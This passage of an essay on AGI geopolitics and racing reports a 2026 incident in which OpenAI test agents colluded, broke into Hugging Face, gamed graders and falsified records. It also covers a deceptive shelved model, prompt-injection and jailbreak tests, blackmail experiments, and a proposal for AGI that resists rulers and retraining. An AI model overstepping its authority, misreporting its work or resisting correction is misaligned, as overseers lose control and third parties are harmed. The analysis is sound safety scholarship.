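Containment usually fails gradually, so the holder has time to change its policy if, for example, it sees Chinese chips improving. An attacker trying to disarm a rival may have no chance to correct a mistake such as missing a nuclear submarine. A holder unsure of its own judgement, or of its next leader's, therefore has good reason to prefer containing a rival to disarming it. This doesn't apply when the rival is about to build something catastrophic, because gradual pressure would work too slowly.

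Containment and bargaining can also support each other. Chip controls give the United States something to trade, since it could relax them in return for inspections or a limit on dangerous training runs. That works only if China believes the United States would relax them. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, it has little reason to accept inspectors and a strong reason to build its own chips.

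## Whether the AI would obey its holder

Containment, bargaining and disarming all assume that the AI does what its holder orders. There are at least three ways it might not.

An AI could misread an order even when it is trying to do what its holder wants. Suppose a holder tells its AI to make sure that no rival can launch a missile this week, and the AI shuts down a power grid that the launch sites share with several cities.

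The AI could exceed its authority to finish a task. For example, an AI told to find out who attacked a hospital's computers might break into a foreign ministry to look for evidence. It would have understood the goal, and might even recognise that nobody had permitted the break-in.

The AI could instead pursue its own goals, which is called loss of control. Such an AI might obey for years because doing so served its goals, then stop once its holder could no longer switch it off.

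At present, outsiders can limit the damage when an AI misreads an order, acts without authorisation or pursues ends of its own. If an American AI blacked out a Chinese city, China could retaliate, so the US government has a strong reason to find out what went wrong. The victim of a break-in can expose it, and rival states could help shut down an AI that had escaped. A holder with a decisive lead would face much less of this pressure. It could still correct a misread order or an unauthorised act if it noticed, but foreign victims couldn't force it to. If the AI had ends of its own, perhaps nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

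Failures that are rare per task would also happen often if many copies of an AI were running. If a million copies each did 10 important tasks a day, and the AI seriously exceeded what its holder had authorised in one task in a million, this would happen 10 times a day.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI exceeding its authority is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent (a copy of a model carrying out a task) was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

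OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

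Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated grader to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that grader. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods, so the attack did not raise their scores.

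The agents were told to use one particular method and did not misread that instruction. An investigation found that they often recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, although Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

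Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. None alerted a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. A holder therefore can't assume that copies of an AI will report one another.

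The agents were also poor judges of who could give them orders. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first accepted as authorisation. An army of such machines might follow commands readily, including ones its commander had not authorised.

OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards used in its public products. It says its usual monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and tools, the model's tendency to compromise other systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

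### Whether the agents wanted power

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Some agents gave several. Ninety-seven wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Almost all of these goals concerned the test, and an agent that wanted lasting power would have had little reason to care so much about its score.

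The agents' attempts at concealment fit this reading. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified records of what it had done, but the agents wrote that they were trying to fool the grader. They seldom discussed hiding from people, who were the ones able to shut them down.

However, 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in getting passwords or control of shared systems, often without a clear plan for using them. Access is useful for almost any goal, so an AI can accumulate power without valuing it for its own sake. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. An AI that did this with a country's power stations or weapons would be dangerous even if its only goal was a high score.

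The investigation also had limits. An agent's written reasoning may leave things out. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So the evidence counts against these agents having a settled wish for power but can't rule it out.

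Developers other than OpenAI also have this problem. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the ratings of newer models

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Two news reports, both based on the Wall Street Journal's, describe the model's test results. According to one, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking.

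Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Governments would face the same problem. A commander wants an AI that doesn't give up when a plan runs into trouble, but that persistence can lead it to exceed its orders.

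OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem and holding the model back. But a newer version was worse than the one before, so a holder can't assume that each generation will be more obedient.

OpenAI reported in its safety overview that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Outsiders understood the July incident largely because they could read the agents' reasoning. If a model misbehaves less but is harder to monitor, its holder will see fewer problems, but some may go undetected.

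Developers also rate how much harm a model could do, which is separate from how well it obeys. OpenAI said in August that Astra-class models may have cyberattack abilities at the "critical" level, the highest on its risk scale. A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it disobeys less often. If it exceeds its authority half as often as the previous model but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

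Anthropic has published ratings of disobedience itself. In its October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report, but the model was much weaker than those of late 2026. All these ratings are for systems that people can still switch off and retrain, so they don't show how an AI would behave if it could prevent that.

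### Safety practice in American and Chinese laboratories

The Future of Life Institute, which is led by Max Tegmark and campaigns against racing to superintelligence, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The indicators covered the companies' risk assessments, the harm their current models do, their safety policies, their plans for controlling far more capable AI, their governance and their disclosures.

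| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Zhipu | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The three companies with the best grades are all American, but xAI and Meta did about as badly as the Chinese companies. So an American lead would bring better safety practice only if one of the top three was ahead. The most important grade here is for plans to control AI far more capable than today's, and none of the eight companies got above a D.

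The index relies heavily on what companies publish. This puts Chinese firms at a disadvantage, because they disclose less and because Chinese law already requires some things that American companies do voluntarily. A good grade also doesn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI had one of the two highest grades seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Direct tests of models avoid some of these problems. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read while they worked. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

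The differences CAISI reported are too large to dismiss just because it works for a government that competes with China. They also matter for obedience, because a holder can't rely on an AI that follows instructions it finds in other people's documents. But DeepSeek has released several models since CAISI's evaluation, and other Chinese laboratories may do better.

Nationality seems to matter less in tests for deception. In one comparison of open models, Zhipu's GLM-5 was deceptive in 14.5% of cases, the lowest rate, while two open models from OpenAI scored 47% and 59%. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was hiding an affair. DeepSeek-R1 tried to blackmail him in 79% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in 96%. Those models are now old, and Anthropic designed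 the situation to leave them few alternatives, but the results give no reason to think that American models were more trustworthy.

We also know more about American failures than Chinese ones. OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack and let outsiders write another. It also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. Chinese companies may have had similar accidents without reporting them, so a shorter public list of incidents in China would not mean that its laboratories were safer.

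### Whether the Party's fear would make it careful

Some people think that the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power would make it quicker than an American government to shut down a disobedient AI. The Party has been willing to give up growth to keep control. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in history, but the company's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in public. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also says that AI should always remain under human control, and the government backs this up by requiring AI companies to pass tests before they offer chatbots to the public.

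But those tests are mainly about speech. In a 2024 document, the country's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as undermining the socialist system, discrimination and infringing people's rights. Testers should find at least 90% of a model's sampled answers acceptable, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The Party's fear has led it to check carefully for the threats it already understands, but a model could pass all these tests and still break into other people's computers to finish a task.

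The holder would also have to hear about a problem in time. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news because their superiors punish the people who report it. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that China announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain on the basis of the false reports, which made the famine worse.

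China's response to Covid-19 supports both sides of the argument over whether it would act in time if its AI stopped obeying. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. Within three weeks, the national government had sealed off the city of 11 million people. The Chinese state was slow to admit the danger but then acted more drastically than most democracies were willing to, though a three-week delay might be too long if AI were improving quickly.

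Bad news can also get lost in an American company, even when nobody fears prison for reporting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of what its models were doing. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant that was, and OpenAI restarted its tests.

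An American company has less control over who else finds out about a break-in by its agents. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In China, the authorities could order the victim to keep quiet.

To stop a problem, leaders have to both hear about it and act on it. As an invented example, suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes on 80% of the warnings it receives. The leaders then hear 41% of warnings. If 50 employees also each have a 2% chance of going public when a warning is blocked, the leaders hear 79%. Now suppose that warnings in China travel only through management, but its leaders act on 90% of those they hear, while in the United States employees can also go public, but leaders act on only half. China would then stop 37% of the problems and the United States 39%.

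So the Party's fear of losing power could offset much of the American advantage in openness, but it is a weak reason to expect China to do better. That fear might also backfire, since leaders who fear their own officials may hand more control to machines because the machines seem more loyal.

### Whose politics the models have

An order never covers everything, so the AI has to fill the gaps with what it learned in training. If American and Chinese models have different political values, they might carry out the same order differently.

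Censorship is the clearest difference. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, and repeated each test 100 times. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. But all the questions were about China, so the study doesn't show whether American models avoid other subjects.

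Chinese models often have the information they leave out of their answers. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning, but the model omitted or reworded it in the answer. There is little evidence so far that training a model to do this makes it better at lying in general, as some people worry. In LieCraft, a hidden-role game used to test older models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o were better at deception than the Chinese models.

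Values are harder to measure than refusals. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues avoided asking models directly for their opinions. They had the models describe about 4,000 political figures, then asked the same models how favourable each description was. Western models tended to describe people associated with human rights and equality more favourably, while non-Western models tended to favour supporters of central control of the economy. The same model could also rate someone differently in Chinese and in English, and ratings varied among the Western models.

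A study of military decisions is closer to what a holder of AGI would need. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios about crises, alliances and intervention. Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and one of Meta's models. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China or Russia. They may have learned this pattern from accounts of what those countries have done.

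Someone in a small country might therefore gain less than expected from an American model, because the model could treat the interventions that O'Rourke and Levin counted as normal behavior for the US government.

Political training can also affect work that seems unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code 19% of the time in ordinary tests. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

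An American model may not share its government's priorities. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, gave models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and worked out what values would best explain their answers. GPT-4o seemed to value American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Forced choices may exaggerate such preferences, but OpenAI presumably did not intend this ranking.

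If each government told its AI to "reduce unrest" in a troubled region, a Chinese model might treat criticism of the government as part of the unrest, while an American one might propose jobs and fairer policing. The American response would be better for the people who live there, but the difference would last only until someone gave more specific orders or retrained the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors, and released the result within weeks of the original's release. A president could have an American model retrained in the other direction about as easily.

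### The dilemma of obedience

If engineers solved these technical problems and built an AI that always did what its holder wanted, it would obey a tyrant as reliably as it would obey an elected government. An AI that could refuse orders would be safer in a tyrant's hands, but it might also refuse a legitimate government's orders.

American developers have published rules on whether their models should obey them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that such plans have needed in the past. To decide whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair and lawful, whether elections, courts and the press can hold the winner to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy.

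OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, ranks the instructions a model may receive and puts OpenAI's at the top. OpenAI says it won't allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

China's AI rules are mostly meant to protect the existing government. Regulations from 2023 prohibit public AI services from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. A model that followed these rules might refuse to help a general overthrow the Party, but they would give it no reason to refuse to help the Party make its own power permanent.

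It's unclear how well models would follow the American rules in a real crisis. The July incident accidentally tested something similar, and most of the agents went along with the group even when they recognised it was doing wrong. A deliberate test would give a model a series of orders that each look routine but add up to a seizure of power, since a real plotter would be unlikely to announce the plan.

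The rules also have gaps. Anthropic says its constitution covers the general versions of Claude, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The military is a likely customer for specialised models. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a company that wants military contracts also has a reason to leave such rules out.

Wrong refusals are a serious problem because lawful orders are far more common than orders that are part of a coup. Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is part of an unlawful seizure of power, and an AI refuses 99% of those orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Because about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes, commanders would soon learn to override them, and anyone planning a coup could use the same override.

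An AI can also act against its holder instead of just refusing orders. In tests before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic told the model to act boldly and gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems and emailed the police or journalists. That might be admirable if the evidence is real, but an enemy could forge evidence to turn a country's AI against its lawful government.

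For this reason Anthropic wants Claude to object openly and stop helping, but not to lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. This seems the best rule for now, because a mistaken refusal then does limited harm and people can correct it. But someone who controls the training can retrain the AI until it agrees. The rule protects against a rogue general who can use the model but not change it, but much less against a president who has taken over the laboratory or a developer who has built in a secret loyalty.

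An AI that resisted retraining would keep its values even if its holder tried to change them, but no one could correct those values if they were wrong. The makers of AI therefore have to decide which they trust less, the people who will control it or their own ability to give it good values.

### An AI that serves no ruler

One proposal is that liberal democracies should deliberately build AGI that isn't aligned with any ruler or operator. It would help meet people's needs and respect their rights, but it would be independent enough to resist anyone who tried to take it over. Humans would live alongside it in something like symbiosis and maintain it from one generation to the next.

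The argument for this compares two kinds of risk. AGI is most likely to turn out to have catastrophic goals when people first build it, and that risk falls sharply if they learn to control it. The risk that someone will misuse an obedient AGI lasts as long as the AGI does, because any new leader might misuse it, so even an excellent first holder would only delay the misuse. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 2% a year, such misuse would be more likely than not within 35 years.

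The closest existing parallels to an AGI that could refuse its holder are institutions. Universities with academic freedom follow their own norms of inquiry, which makes it harder for powerful people to use them for other purposes. A constitutional court can rule against the government that appointed its judges. Such an AGI could be publicly or privately owned, as energy companies are, as long as no owner could use it against everyone else.

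If developers release only AI that seems perfectly obedient, an AI with other goals has an incentive to hide them. Developers who wanted only to rule out dangerous goals could tolerate some harmless ones, so the AI could reveal more and might have less reason to deceive them. This is speculative, since a dangerous AI would still have to hide its goals to avoid being shut down.

If democracies let authoritarian states share the AGI without conditions, it would do little to protect rights, but excluding those states would give them more reason to build obedient AGI of their own. The proposal aims to make the AGI so productive that other countries would accept democratic rights in order to join. That would require the democracies to build it first, which brings back the race and the temptation to neglect safety.

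The comparison with courts is also limited, because judges retire, legislatures can amend constitutions, and courts need other people to enforce their rulings. An AGI strong enough to resist every would-be dictator might also resist a large democratic majority that had good reasons to change it. Nobody can predict what other preferences it would develop, either.

The proposal makes most sense if we can give an AI good values but can't keep power out of bad hands. The July incident suggests that developers can't yet reliably make an AI stop when its task is impossible, so it is much too early to give one the power to overrule every government. Even if the method were ready, the companies and governments able to build such an AGI would have to give up control of it just when that control was most valuable.

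## Weighing a better holder against a more dangerous race

Racing to build AGI could make it more likely that the West holds it, but also that nobody controls it. Losing control would ruin the outcome even if the West would have won without racing. A small increase in that risk can therefore offset a much larger increase in the chance that the West holds AGI.

### How much danger a Western holder is worth

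Let *c* be the chance that the AI stays under its holder's control, and *p* the chance that this holder is Western rather than a rival. Let *W* be the value of a world with a Western holder and *R* the value of one with a rival holder, on a scale where 1 is the best possible future and 0 is a future in which people have lost control. The expected value of the future is then:

*c*[*pW* + (1 − *p*)*R*]

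Suppose racing raises *p* by *a* but lowers *c* by *b*, because hurried developers take fewer precautions. The expected value becomes:

(*c* − *b*)[(*p* + *a*)*W* + (1 − *p* − *a*)*R*]

Racing raises the amount in square brackets by *a*(*W* − *R*). Setting the two expected values equal gives the largest loss of control that racing could cause without doing net harm:

*b* = *c* × *a*(*W* − *R*) ÷ [(*p* + *a*)*W* + (1 − *p* − *a*)*R*]

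Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of staying under control without racing, and racing raises the chance of a Western holder from 70% to 80%. Let *W* be 0.6 for a Western holder, which might also govern badly, and let *R* be 0.4 for the rival. Then *b* is 0.8 × 0.02 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.029, so racing does net harm if it lowers the chance of keeping control by more than 2.9 percentage points. If *R* is only 0.1, that threshold rises to 8 points.

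These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. But the formula shows how far fear of a rival can justify racing. Even if a rival's victory were as bad as losing control, so that *R* was 0, the limit would be 10 points. To accept more than that, someone would have to think life under the rival would be worse than an AI takeover.

The formula also assumes that both sides are equally likely to keep control. If Chinese developers had only a 60% chance, we could multiply *R* by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, which lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises the limit from 2.9 points to 4.4. But a nuclear war would also be worth close to 0, so any extra risk of war counts toward the same limit.

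### If nobody ends up dominant

The calculation so far applies only if somebody gains a decisive lead. Let *q* be the chance that nobody does and no singleton forms, and let *M* be the value of that world. The expected value without racing is then *c*[*qM* + (1 − *q*)(*pW* + (1 − *p*)*R*)].

Suppose *q* is 50% and *M* is 0.7, slightly better than a world with a Western holder, because several powers can still check one another. The table shows by how many percentage points racing may lower the chance of control.

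| | *R* = 0.4 | *R* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody always gains a decisive lead | 2.9 | 8 |
| Half the time nobody does, whether or not the West races | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Racing cuts the chance of no singleton from 50% to 40% | None | 0.7 |

When *R* is 0.4 and racing makes a singleton more likely, racing does harm even if it has no effect on safety, because it replaces some of the best outcomes with worse ones. Someone who expects a world of several AGI powers to be violent would disagree, and might set *M* at 0.3, which would make the limits in the last row 6.3 and 8.6 points. Judging a race therefore requires an opinion about a world without a winner, as well as about America and China.

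### How fear makes a race more dangerous

In reality, *b* depends partly on how much the competitors fear one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

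A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, *e*, therefore measures how much worse each side thinks the other's victory would be than its own. If a side values its own victory at *W* and its rival's at *R*, then *e* = 1 − *R* ÷ *W*. With *W* at 0.6, enmity is one third if *R* is 0.4 and five sixths if *R* is 0.1.

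Suppose none of the teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little gives a team a slightly better chance of winning, which is worth more to a team with greater enmity, *e*. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely. With *n* teams and a maximum capability of *μ*, these effects balance when safety is *μ* ÷ (*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

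The next table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | *R* = 0.4 (enmity ⅓) | *R* = 0.1 (enmity ⅚) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 64% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 60% |

Fear of a rival seems to justify taking more risk, but it also makes the race riskier. An American who lowers *R* from 0.4 to 0.1 will tolerate a loss of 8 points of control instead of 2.9. If the Chinese think equally badly of an American victory, the chance of disaster in the model rises by between 14 and 40 points. An increase is plausible, though the percentages aren't forecasts. People who publicly describe a rival's victory as the end of freedom may therefore be adding to the danger.

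Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, and an enmity of five sixths, the 40% rises to 76%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. However, a single Western project would also concentrate power at home.

The paper's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team only needs to stay ahead of the second-best, and its safety level is its lead divided by enmity. It can therefore take every precaution and stay ahead only if its lead is large enough. That is a good argument for chip controls, if the leader really uses its lead for safety. A team that fears its rivals more also needs a longer lead before it will take every precaution. With an enmity of five sixths, it needs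 two and a half times the lead it would need with an enmity of one third.

The teams in this model can't make agreements. Inspections might make a race worse if they revealed only how close each laboratory was to AGI, but if inspectors could confirm that both sides were taking precautions, each side would have a reason to keep taking them.

### Whether the race defeats itself

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, unlike an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. Both would lose, he thinks, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

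Tegmark thinks *c* would be close to 0 for either side. Racing would then achieve little, because the West would not really hold an AI it couldn't control. If *c* were 0.1 instead of 0.8, racing would be worthwhile only if it lowered *c* by no more than 0.4 percentage points when *R* is 0.4, or 1 percentage point when *R* is 0.1.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals, such as developing medicines or driving cars. Governments would let companies build any tool that met national safety standards, but would not allow AGI until its developers could show with numbers that it was safe. He compares this to nuclear reactors, which regulators approve only if the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and then to press other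 countries to do the same.

This depends on both governments sharing his pessimism. A government that trusts its own engineers to control AGI will see an ordinary arms race and want to win it. It has also become harder to say what counts as tool AI, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay thinks the main question is whether loss of control is a greater danger than nearly permanent authoritarianism. The commenter suspects that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, but the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. These figures are a guess about Amodei's beliefs, but they would explain how two people who both take AI risk seriously could disagree about racing.

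Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts two assumptions made by supporters of racing should be afraid to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their survival. The paper takes no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

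The first danger they find is war, since China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. China might hold back if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race against. It might hold back if it didn't know about the project, but an effort on that scale would be very hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, which would mean the race was close and neither side had time for safety. China can keep up if it can steal American research, and it has more reason to attack if it can't. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

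If AGI would give its holder a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every army could defeat its owner's. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead, which would leave engineers little time to develop new ways of controlling it.

Finally, the people who controlled such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make this worse, because a hurried and secret project leaves less room for public oversight. If racing weakened the checks on the Western holder enough to cut *W* from 0.6 to 0.575, that would cancel the whole gain from racing when *R* is 0.4, even if racing had no effect on control of the AI.

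They give an example in which racing still looks rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence, which it thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would accept a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 20% one. But inspections that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse that decision.

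Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. If both powers hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each side would therefore rather hold back as long as it believes the other will, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing describe, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

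With those payoffs, it wouldn't need to be very confident. If *t* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so holding back is better once *t* is above one ninth. But if mutual restraint were worth only 2.5, *t* would have to be above two thirds. The case for cooperation therefore depends on both how bad one thinks a race would be and how much one trusts the other side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

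Verification looks harder now than it did in 2024, when Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026, the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and may use the same kinds of chips to train new models and run existing ones.

Their criticism also applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring overwhelming power.

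### What restraint would cost

Even in a trust dilemma, holding back is a mistake if the other side races. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that a careful America might lose its lead to China. The strength of that objection depends on how much of the lead America would give up by taking precautions.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety rules American legislators have proposed would add little to the cost of training AI models. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, while training the next large model could cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of the cost of training. He adds another 1% for rules that safety advocates might want next, such as independent audits and chips that report their location.

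If America had 10 times as much compute as China, a 2% cost from the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, so the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days. Chip sales matter far more. He cites an IFP projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

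He also thinks safety rules could lengthen the lead. Data centres secure enough to contain an AI are also harder for Chinese spies to get into, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Signs that America takes safety seriously might strengthen Chinese officials who want to do the same.

Alexander's estimate covers disclosure, testing and audits, but not rules that make developers wait, possibly for months. He accepts that stricter rules might one day slow America substantially, perhaps just as China overcomes its chip shortage.

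Slowing down might still shrink the American lead less than it seems to, if Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that American companies could slow together and stay ahead, since foreign laboratories would have fewer new American abilities to copy. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. IFP's rough estimate that distillation recovers half of China's 13-month disadvantage in chips offers some support. But the essay also describes companies delaying releases while continuing to advance internally, which would protect the lead without giving safety researchers much more time before the next model existed.

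### Amodei's call to slow down

In May 2026 Anthropic was urging America to extend its lead over China, but in September its chief executive called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that Amodei thinks agents as disobedient as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet.

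He proposes to slow AI progress without stopping the training of models. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law might prevent this. Democracies would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks another year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

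Amodei says this need not end America's lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his conditions, which include restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing model theft and distillation. He therefore wants to slow both countries at once, America by agreement and China by denying it supplies.

The formula for racing can also be used to assess slowing down. Suppose a slowdown lowered the chance of a Western holder from 80% to 70% but raised the chance of keeping control to 80%. It would be worthwhile if the chance of keeping control would otherwise have been below about 77% when *R* is 0.4, or below 72% when *R* is 0.1. If Amodei is right about what an extra year could achieve, a slowdown could meet either condition.

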